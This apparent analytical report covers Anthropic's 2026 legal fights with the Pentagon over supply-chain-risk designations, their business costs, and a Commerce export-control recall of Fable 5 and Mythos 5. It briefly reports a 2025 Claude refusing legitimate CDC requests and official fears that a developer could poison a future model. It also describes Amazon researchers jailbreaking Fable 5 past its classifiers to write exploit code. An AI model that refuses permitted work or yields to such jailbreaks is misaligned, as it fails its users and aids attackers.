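Hegseth relied on two laws that let officials exclude a supplier without the usual process for banning a contractor. Congress passed the older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it worried that a global technology industry left military networks open to attack. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

Under the 2010 law, the defense secretary may exclude a supplier from the Pentagon's national security systems, such as those used in intelligence, military command or weapons. The exclusion can extend to technology that contractors buy for those systems. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage such a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Before acting, the secretary must find in writing that less intrusive measures are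 not reasonably available, and must explain to congressional committees which ones the department considered. The online law journal Just Security describes this as a tailored power to protect the most sensitive military systems.

The 2018 law gives a similar power to the head of any federal agency and covers information technology more broadly. It also defines risk more widely, including sabotage or manipulation by "any person" without mentioning an adversary. Under the U.S. Code section *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*, the agency's chief acquisition and information officers must jointly recommend the action, and the agency must notify the supplier before acting. An agency head who finds an urgent national security interest can act first and give notice later. Hegseth used this exception.

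Neither law supports the ban on "any commercial activity". Both cover what the government buys, directly or through its contractors, in order to keep dangerous products out of government systems. Hegseth's order also covered other companies' investments in Anthropic and their sales to it, even though military suppliers such as Amazon and Google don't put any Anthropic product into a military system by renting computing power to Anthropic.

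The government's lawyers conceded that this part of the order had no basis in any statute. They asked Lin to disregard it, arguing that Hegseth could not have meant something he so clearly lacked the power to do. They also described the formal designation as much narrower. The law firm Wiley reports in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* that the Justice Department told the court contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Under the 2010 law, they could even use it to write software for a national security system, as long as they did so under a general licence and Anthropic was not a formal subcontractor.

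Lin did not accept that the order could be ignored. Hegseth had called his decision final, had never withdrawn it, and ran the department that would enforce it. The government's lawyers had also refused to agree to an injunction against it. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon has wide freedom to choose its contractors, so it could enforce the boycott quietly by denying new work to companies that ignored it.

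That last point limits what her ruling can do. A court can strike down an order to boycott, but a company that loses its next military contract will rarely be able to prove that its dealings with Anthropic were the reason. The threat could therefore keep some of its force without legal authority, depending on how much the company wants to please the Pentagon.

### Two courts and one memo

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because it had to challenge the designations in different courts. Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, explains that a company excluded under the 2018 law can petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of receiving notice. Anthropic challenged the 2010-law designation and the two social media posts in Lin's court in California.

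On 26 March Lin suspended the measures before her while the case went on, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of AI during an active conflict. The Pentagon reaffirmed that designation on 3 June, and Anthropic filed another petition against the new decision, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*. The D.C. Circuit decided both petitions together.

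| | District court in California (Judge Lin) | D.C. Circuit (2–1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Measures under review | Trump's and Hegseth's posts, and the designation under the 2010 law | The designation under the 2018 law |
| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No. Open disagreement over contract terms is not sabotage | Yes. The Pentagon had ample support for its view |
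| Could the Pentagon act without warning? | No. It showed no urgency | Yes, on urgent national security grounds |
| Did the government violate the Constitution? | Yes. It punished speech and denied due process | No |
| Result | Anthropic won most of its claims | The exclusion stands |

### Why Lin ruled for Anthropic

Lin's main finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech. To prove retaliation, a company must show that it said something the First Amendment protects, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government must then show that it would have done the same without the speech.

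Much of the proof came from the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract terms quietly. Lin rejected this because the Pentagon had accepted the two limits for two years, and the record contained no mention of a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

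This protects usage limits less than it may seem to. Lin treated Anthropic's statements about its limits as protected speech, but she also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and it could do so because it disliked the limits. Under her reasoning, the government may not punish a developer for arguing publicly that an AI model is unfit for a certain use. A developer that kept the same limits but said little about them would find it harder to prove retaliation if it were shut out.

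On due process, Lin found that the government had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work without first giving it a chance to answer. An answer would have mattered because Michael's memo rested on the mistaken claim that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Once Anthropic has delivered a model for use on military systems, it can't access the model, alter it, switch it off or see what users type into it. A new version is a separate model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before the Pentagon decides whether to install it.

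The government's explanation changed during the case. Michael told the court on 17 March that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation, but in his 24 March statement he discussed only the danger of model updates. By the summer the government was arguing that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other opaque AI model, so Lin concluded that the government's only objection specific to Anthropic was that it did not trust the company.

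Lin also held that the company did not fit the 2010 law's definition of a risk, which she read as aimed at covert acts by hostile parties. A company that states its terms openly and offers to help its customer switch suppliers, as Amodei repeatedly had, is not behaving like a saboteur. The Pentagon had also made procedural errors. It did not discuss less intrusive measures in its letters to Congress, and its own rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, not from the official negotiating the contract.

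Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by telling agencies to stop using its products, mainly because the company had not shown which limit he had crossed. She still blocked agencies from carrying out the order because it was retaliatory. A president who told agencies to drop a developer's models for some other reason, in more careful language, might well succeed.

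### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon "had ample support for its conclusion" that keeping Claude in its information systems, whether through its own use or its contractors', was a risk of the kind the 2018 law covers. As Bot Mutiny notes, their account of the Pentagon's reasons drew largely on an under secretary's memo, so the courts were considering much the same justification.

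The government fears that Anthropic might subvert a future version of Claude. This could happen without a hidden switch, because a developer shapes a model's behaviour during training and nobody can fully inspect the result. If the developer objects to some lawful military uses, the Pentagon can't be sure that the next version will carry them out.

Katsas and Rao had already shown sympathy for this view at the hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas as saying that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao as calling it "a fundamental black box". Both questioned whether a court could second-guess the secretary on such a matter. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, they later ruled that weighing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility, and that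 he had stayed within the limits of the 2018 law and the Constitution.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic "did fall" within the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, but this is almost certainly a slip for "did not". The majority held that the law covered Claude, so agreeing with them on that point would have been a strange reason to dissent. Henderson had also sharply criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing. She therefore very probably disagreed with the majority about what the statute means and whether it applies to a supplier that has openly refused a customer's terms.

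Other critics have made similar objections. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, faults the panel for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words point to different threats. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

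The laws' different wording explains part of the split. Lin could say that Anthropic was not an adversary, while the D.C. Circuit was applying a definition that covers any person. The measures also differed, because the D.C. Circuit did not have to rule on the boycott or the government-wide ban. But these differences don't explain the disagreement about the Constitution, since the same officials made both designations in the same week for the same reasons, and the First Amendment applies equally under either statute. The D.C. Circuit was more willing than Lin to trust the Pentagon's judgment about a military risk.

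### Should the military rely on a supplier with limits?

The government has a good argument that doesn't depend on sabotage. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the Trump administration, filed the only outside brief on the Pentagon's side in the D.C. Circuit. AFPI argues that a vendor able to withhold, alter or set conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk even if it means no harm, and that decisions about war should stay with officials who answer to voters.

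Commanders need to know before an operation what their tools will do, but it isn't always clear what the two limits forbid. A drone that chooses among targets a human has approved might or might not count as autonomous. If Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about such a case, the Pentagon would have to stop, ask, or go ahead and risk a lawsuit. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception. Even if Anthropic always agreed, requiring that call would give a private company some control over military operations.

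The government also worried about Claude itself. At the hearing before Lin, according to Lawfare, it argued that Anthropic might have built undisclosed guardrails into its products that reflected the company's private view of morality and could endanger soldiers and civilians. This concern has some basis, because in 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nobody suggested malice, but the incident shows that safety training can interfere with legitimate government work.

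These are good reasons for the Pentagon not to buy Claude. They may also justify keeping it out of military products that contractors build, since declining to buy from Anthropic would not stop a contractor from using Claude in a weapons system. Lin answered that ordinary procurement rules already deal with risky subcontractors, and that Michael never raised this problem in his memo. That is a fair criticism of the Pentagon's process, but a more careful memo could have included it.

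The risk that Claude might hesitate in combat does not justify removing it from a housing agency, still less stopping Amazon from renting chips to Anthropic. The same risk applies to every frontier developer, because all of their models are opaque and trained to refuse some requests. A developer that signed the Pentagon's terms could still supply a model that refused an order. Anthropic differed in saying in advance what it would not support, which arguably gave the Pentagon more warning than it would get from a quieter supplier.

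The D.C. Circuit's reasoning is therefore more worrying for safety-focused developers than its narrow result suggests. If an opaque model and an official's distrust are enough to make a company a supply-chain risk, officials could designate any developer they chose. Dropping the contract limits might not help. Lin noted that the government still feared Anthropic would quietly build its moral views into a model whatever the contract said, and she took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February would not have protected the company. On that view, the safety training central to such a developer's work could count against it.

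### What remains in force

The exclusion under the 2018 law is still in force. It allows the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its information systems and to bar its contractors from using Claude in work that involves those systems. Lin's decision did not affect this exclusion, which was not part of the case before her.

Almost none of the other measures remain in force. Lin found that Anthropic was entitled to have Hegseth's order and the designation under the 2010 law set aside, and to a permanent injunction against the unlawful measures. She refused the government's request to delay the injunction by a week. Civilian agencies may still decide for themselves to use another model, but they may not drop Claude to carry out Trump's order. Military contractors may supply Anthropic, invest in it and use its products in their other work.

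Higher courts could still change this. When Lin ruled, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. The government had already appealed her temporary March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, but both sides agreed to pause that case until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. If the Ninth Circuit adopted the D.C. Circuit's deferential approach, it might restore the designation under the 2010 law. Restoring the boycott would be much harder, since the government has admitted it was unauthorised.

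On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing by the three judges or by the full court. Its main argument, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), is that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's decision and with earlier cases.

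The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence because the full court grants very few rehearing requests, but it is most likely to rehear split decisions on new and important questions, like this one.

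A ruling in another case supports Anthropic's argument about notice. On 18 August 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled for Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had put on a public list of Chinese military companies. According to Lin, the court held that the government must tell a company what evidence it has and let it reply before labelling it a security risk, unless the government specifically shows that the matter is urgent. Anthropic could reasonably argue that an American company should get at least as much warning as Hesai. The Pentagon's best answer is that the 2018 law expressly allows urgent action, though Michael's "very close" email makes the urgency look doubtful.

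However, a victory on notice alone might change little. In the Hesai case, the court sent the matter back to the Pentagon but left the label in place while officials corrected their mistakes. The Pentagon could likewise correct its mistakes in Anthropic's case and keep the designation, especially as it already reaffirmed it in June. Even if the court agreed to rehear the case, Claude would remain excluded from military systems unless the court also suspended the exclusion. To be secure against another designation on the same grounds, Anthropic needs the court to rule that refusing a customer's terms does not make a supplier a security risk.

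## What did the blacklisting cost, and did suppliers go along with it?

Hegseth's order of 27 February 2026 required military contractors, including Anthropic's main cloud providers, to stop dealing with the company. Civilian agencies dropped Claude within days, and some defence companies began looking for other models. The cloud providers kept supplying Anthropic, and its revenue more than doubled in the next quarter.

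This was still a mild test of whether a state can exclude a developer through other firms. The Pentagon's formal notice reached Anthropic five days after Hegseth's post and was far narrower. A court suspended the boycott after 27 days, and the Pentagon never enforced the boycott's broadest terms.

### Who complied, and how fast

Federal agencies began cutting off Claude on the same Friday that Trump told them to. The agency dates below come from the August judgment of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and the company responses come from O'Brien and Toropin (2026), *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'*.

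| Date in 2026 | Organisation | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 February | General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies | Suspended all Anthropic models on its shared AI platform |
| 27 February | Office of Personnel Management | Blocked Claude |
| 28 February | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Refused a request to authorise Claude and prohibited its use |
| 2 March | Treasury | Announced that it was ending all use of Anthropic's products |
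| 3 March | Department of Veterans Affairs | Suspended access until it received further guidance |
| By 6 March | Lockheed Martin | Said it would follow the government's direction and look to other providers |
| By 6 March | Microsoft | Said it could keep working with Anthropic on non-defence projects |

The civilian agencies were following Trump's instruction, not acting on security concerns of their own, and several acted before the Pentagon had written its memo on the risk. Obeying cost them little. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic's AI Business* (2026) reports that the State Department's first deal for Claude was worth $19,000. Under a broader agreement, agencies could use Claude for a nominal $1.

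Some agencies also put pressure on their contractors. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor). The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear arsenal, told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's models. One of Anthropic's business partners switched to a competing model to serve a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The exclusion therefore spread through other companies in civilian government work, although neither supply-chain law had been used to ban Claude there.

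Lockheed Martin's compliance was predictable, since it makes most of its money from the US government. The company also told reporters that it expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any single supplier of language models. Other contractors found complying harder. In a brief to the court, several trade associations described terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and members who would have to re-engineer their government products. They also said there was no clear guidance on what to do about work that Claude had already helped to produce.

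### Why the cloud companies kept supplying Anthropic

Microsoft said its lawyers had studied the rule before it decided to continue working with Anthropic. Google and Amazon reached the same conclusion and kept Claude available to customers except for Defense Department work. All three followed the formal designation, which let them lawfully keep most of their business with Anthropic, and none publicly defied Hegseth.

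Amodei said the formal notice covered Claude only where customers used it as a "direct part of" their military contracts. In *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*, Mowshowitz thought that Hegseth's post would have destroyed Anthropic if the Pentagon had carried it out as written, but that the official notice would not be too disruptive. A cloud provider could comply with the notice by keeping Claude out of its defence projects, and hope nobody would enforce the post.

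The cloud companies also had less reason than Lockheed to please the Pentagon, because most of their customers are private businesses, and they stood to lose money if Anthropic failed. They later did far more than keep existing services running. Between March and May, Google agreed to buy shares in Anthropic, and Google and Amazon took on the current cloud contracts. In the same period SpaceX, another military contractor, agreed to rent Anthropic a data centre that runs on Nvidia chips.

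Hegseth's post, read literally, prohibited all of this. But by April the court had suspended the boycott, so most of these deals carried much less legal risk than they would have in early March. They show that the suppliers still wanted Anthropic's business and did not fear the Pentagon enough to give it up, but we can't infer from them what the suppliers would have done if the courts had let the order stand.

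### What people expected it to cost

The most alarming predictions came from people who assumed that companies would have to follow the post literally. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, told Bloomberg Government that losing every customer that does business with the military would be "a death blow". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, called the move "attempted corporate murder" and wrote that Nvidia, Amazon and Google would have to divest from Anthropic if Hegseth got his way.

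It would be unfair to count these as failed forecasts. Bullock was also right that the law Hegseth was relying on was quite narrow, and that a court might grant Anthropic temporary relief. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, correctly expected courts to throw out a wider ban quickly, and he was right that the government might try one anyway.

Anthropic's own estimate also assumed that the designation and the associated restrictions would stand in full. In that case, it told the District Court, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, reducing its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic had an incentive to stress the danger because it was asking for an emergency order, but its witnesses were under oath.

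Almost none of those billions could have come from the government. Contracting records show the Pentagon paid Anthropic only $2 million in 2025. Government agencies account for less than 1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). The expected damage depended on private companies dropping Claude because they had to or were afraid.

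More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the government's actions, and the company told the court that they had expressed "deep fear, confusion, and doubt". Investors raised similar concerns. It is undisputed that defence contractors began reviewing their use of Claude before the court stepped in, and that many were looking to end it.

Prediction market forecasts were much less alarming. In March, *Mantic Monday*, a column about such markets, put the chance that the designation would survive at 28 percent and argued that the consequences might not be so bad even if it did. One of the two designations did survive in the D.C. Circuit, but it affected so little of Anthropic's business that the company could still hold a very large share offering two months later.

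### What Anthropic actually lost

The documented losses are small. They include the Pentagon agreement, a handful of nearly free civilian deals and the partner's work for the Food and Drug Administration. The partner's whole contract with Anthropic was worth several million dollars a year, and it is unclear how much of that Anthropic lost. The Pentagon agreement allowed spending of up to $200 million, which is little more than one day of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace ($17 billion over 92 days, or about $185 million a day).

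Meanwhile, Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Nolan also reports $11.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026, and Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a market commentary, gives $4.8 billion for the first.

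Anthropic kept gaining large customers during the worst weeks of the dispute. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 6 April that more than 1,000 businesses were spending at least $1 million a year with Anthropic, up from 500 at the end of February. The dispute may even have won it some business. The Miami Herald reports that Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, said some customers respected the company for showing its principles. More than a million people a day signed up for Claude in the first week of March, and it became the top AI app in Apple's store in over 20 countries. Many of them probably used the free version, so the surge is better evidence of Anthropic's reputation than of its income.

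Investors also came back quickly. Anthropic was worth $380 billion when Hegseth made his announcement. In late May it raised $65 billion at a valuation of about $965 billion, according to Particle News. On 19 November it went public, selling about $81 billion of shares at $83 each. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, reported that the first day's trading valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

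The November offering is better evidence than the May round because by then the D.C. Circuit had upheld the Pentagon's remaining designation. Buyers knew that Claude might stay out of military systems for years and bought the shares anyway. But Judge Lin had ruled the boycott unlawful in August, so they were not pricing it in.

### Why growth doesn't prove resilience

A company's revenue can grow quickly even while an exclusion is costing it more than a billion dollars. Anthropic's revenue from April to September was $28.6 billion. Suppose the blacklisting had reduced it by 5 percent through lost and delayed sales. Revenue would otherwise have been $28.6 billion / 0.95 = $30.1 billion, so the blacklisting would have cost Anthropic $1.5 billion in revenue.

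That loss would not show in the published figures. Nolan gives second-quarter growth of about 144 percent. In this example, growth would have been 157 percent without the order, and nobody outside the company could have known which figure to expect. The 5 percent is only an illustration, but it shows that the growth figures can't rule out a loss almost as large as the one Anthropic had feared.

Anthropic was also short of compute that spring. A company that can't serve everyone who wants its product loses little when a few customers leave, because others use the capacity. The same departures would hurt much more in a slump, when no other customers would be waiting to replace them.

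The slowdown in the third quarter isn't good evidence of harm either. Growth fell to 47 percent, but the Pentagon's remaining designation was in force through both quarters, so it can't easily explain the difference between them. Mowshowitz blames disappointing models, stronger competition from OpenAI and perhaps a seasonal dip. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Anthropic's June shutdown of two models may have contributed, although a different government order led to it.

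Anthropic's draft prospectus suggests that the company hadn't found a large loss by the autumn. In the draft, quoted in Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of Trump's order and the designation. Companies can get into legal trouble for describing a loss as merely possible when they know it has already happened. But a loss has to be very large to be material to a company of this size, and it's hard to count potential customers who never made contact.

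Some costs could also appear later. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned investors the dispute might lead customers to delay purchases, forgo them or demand extra contractual protections. A buyer planning a system that must last five years may choose a competitor to avoid the risk, and that lost sale would not show up as a terminated contract.

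The most serious problem with the evidence is that no quarter's results show the effects of a working boycott. The court suspended the boycott before the second quarter began, so Anthropic's sworn forecast remains untested. The figures show that the company could withstand the loss of its military business and a month of alarm among its customers.

### Could the Pentagon replace Claude?

The Pentagon found new suppliers quickly. OpenAI announced a deal to replace Claude in classified military systems within hours of Hegseth's post. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and the company had to amend it.

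On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. They include cloud and chip providers as well as model developers, so the Pentagon had not found eight substitutes for Claude. It was unclear whether all eight already had permission to run their systems on those networks.

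The Pentagon followed through on its move away from Claude. By mid-June it said it had shifted at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). It was a little over 100 days into the 180-day period it had set itself, which began in early March, so it was on schedule. But the figure comes from the Pentagon, which wanted to show that it could manage without Anthropic, and a count of workflows doesn't show how well the replacements performed or whether the remaining workflows were the hardest to move.

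Still, Anthropic had started from a strong position. Of the companies first chosen for the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, only Anthropic also had models in classified Pentagon work, through a partnership with the defence software company Palantir. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that Anthropic had paved the way for the others. Being first didn't make Anthropic hard to replace, because competitors could follow the same path through security approval.

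Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, concluded that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Kahn also welcomed the move to several models because it lets military users compare their answers. A Pentagon with many suppliers can more easily dismiss any one of them, including over its usage limits. Anthropic could return under the same policy as one supplier among several, but it would have less influence over the terms than it had in 2025.

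Other parts of the government soon wanted Anthropic's newest work. On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a programme to use its new Mythos model to find and fix weaknesses in software before attackers exploit them. Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos before making it available outside the company, and later gave government partners access.

Ten days after the announcement, Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. According to news reports cited by the District Court, the White House budget office was preparing rules that would let agencies use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun deploying it. NASA had ended at least some access to Anthropic's services only weeks earlier. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was then supposed to be removing Anthropic's products from its systems.

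So officials could replace Claude for routine work, but they did not want to go without a capability they thought other models lacked. Being ahead gives a developer some protection, and Lin treated the continuing talks as evidence that the government did not really see Anthropic as a saboteur. But that protection is limited. Competitors can catch up within months, and the government's interest did not stop the Commerce Department from restricting Anthropic's best models in June. That interest also does not show how much the government would have paid, because Anthropic committed resources to the security work at no charge to national security customers.

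### What a fully enforced boycott would have reached

If every military contractor had obeyed Hegseth's order, Anthropic would have lost Amazon and Google as compute suppliers, investors and resellers. Almost half of Anthropic's sales came through cloud marketplaces. Some marketplace customers could have bought directly from Anthropic, but the company would have had too few chips to serve them.

The ban would also have affected Anthropic's other customers. Many large companies sell something to the military, even if it's only office software or airline seats, and each would have had to stop its programmers from using Claude. Few big customers would have been left, though an executive at an AI start-up was surely exaggerating when he or she told Bloomberg Government that virtually every company that builds software did business with Anthropic.

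Money would have been little help because Anthropic could not have bought chips from companies forbidden to sell to it, and the few cloud providers with no military business had far too little capacity. Anthropic might have kept a small service running and continued some research, but it would have fallen behind the frontier within months.

The government would have had trouble enforcing such a ban. The Pentagon still needed Claude during the phase-out, and it used the model through Palantir and cloud companies. Those contractors could hardly deliver Claude to the military while having no commercial dealings with its maker. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft had all refused to obey, the Pentagon would have had to drop the companies that run much of its computing. All three were also among the eight companies whose help it wanted for classified AI.

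However, the government might have frightened the other providers just by quietly denying new work to one. A provider deciding whether to obey would have weighed its military contracts and its broader standing with the government against one customer. In early March nobody knew how quickly a court would act or how it would rule.

If every supplier had stopped serving Anthropic on 27 February and resumed when the court suspended the boycott 27 days later, Anthropic would have lost about $1.4 billion in sales at the first quarter's average pace (27 × $4.8 billion / 90). Its customers would have spent those weeks moving to other models, and some would not have returned. Anthropic avoided this because its largest suppliers kept serving it while the case was in court.

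## Can a government take a developer's models off the market?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models in a single evening. The Pentagon's boycott depended on other companies obeying it, but this order went directly to Anthropic, so loyal suppliers could not protect it. The department lifted the order 18 days later, after Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and made promises about future models. By then OpenAI had also held back a release at the government's request.

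### Three days from release to recall

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model but have different safeguards, as Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block anything that looks like hacking.

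Amazon researchers soon found a jailbreak, a way around such safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites Politico as reporting that officials asked Amodei to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that he resisted.

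The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that "until further notice" it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The order applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

This rule still allowed Americans to use the models, but Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones, so it shut both models down for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

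After daily talks, Lutnick partly relented in a letter on 26 June. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that he let more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5, and that foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic could use it too. The letter did not mention Fable 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

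### How an is-informed letter works

The US Commerce Department normally publishes lists of which goods, software and technology need an export licence for which destinations, and exporters check their products against them. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also use an is-informed letter to tell one company privately that a particular export now needs a licence, even if no published rule requires one.

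BIS has sent such letters fairly often to American makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about specific customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Public rules often follow. The letter to Anthropic was far broader because it covered every foreign person. This included foreign nationals inside the United States, because showing them controlled technology counts as a "deemed export".

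The procedure is quick because few people have to agree. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but BIS does not need their approval for an is-informed letter, and the company gets no hearing beforehand. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional committee in July that the Anthropic order had not gone through interagency review and had not required it (S&P Global, 2026).

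*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, gives the fullest legal analysis. Lutnick relied on two powers. One comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

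It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. A customer who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer, but the model never leaves the data centre. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress is also considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that BIS does not already have it.

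The Act also defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not name such an item. The government could point to hacking tools, some of which US rules already control, and argue that a model able to write attack code supplies the information necessary to develop them. That argument would justify controlling what the model produces for hackers better than controlling a lawyer's use of it to draft a contract.

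The order's worldwide scope is even harder to defend. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gives some factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence, but knows of no precedent for applying a rule tied to particular countries to all foreigners. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had followed the consultation and public notice requirements that the Act sets before the department can control an emerging technology, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

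A customer, Legion LegalTech, brought the first lawsuit. The Californian company makes software for lawyers, and it had built its product on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers in Canada, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion argued that the order went beyond the export-control statute. Lutnick lifted the order about a week later, so Legion had little left to ask a judge for, and the legal questions were not settled.

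### Security measure or political pressure?

The government had reason to worry about these models. Mythos had already found 23,019 software issues, including 6,202 of high or critical severity, according to InfoQ (2026). Attackers could use the same ability to break into systems. Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards, so a jailbreak that worked broadly would give the public, and foreign intelligence services, something close to Mythos. They would keep what they had learned from it even if the model were later recalled.

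Semafor reported that officials also thought Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to partners with overly close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. This may explain why the order also covered Mythos, even though Amazon's finding was about Fable.

Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the jailbreak was trivial and essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It also warned that applying the same standard to all developers would stop nearly all new releases, because none of them can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

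Anthropic then ran the tasks in Amazon's report on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit. If these results are right, keeping Fable 5 from Chinese intelligence did little good, at least for this jailbreak. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that dozens of security executives sided with Anthropic in a public letter and called the capability a normal feature of any model that writes secure code.

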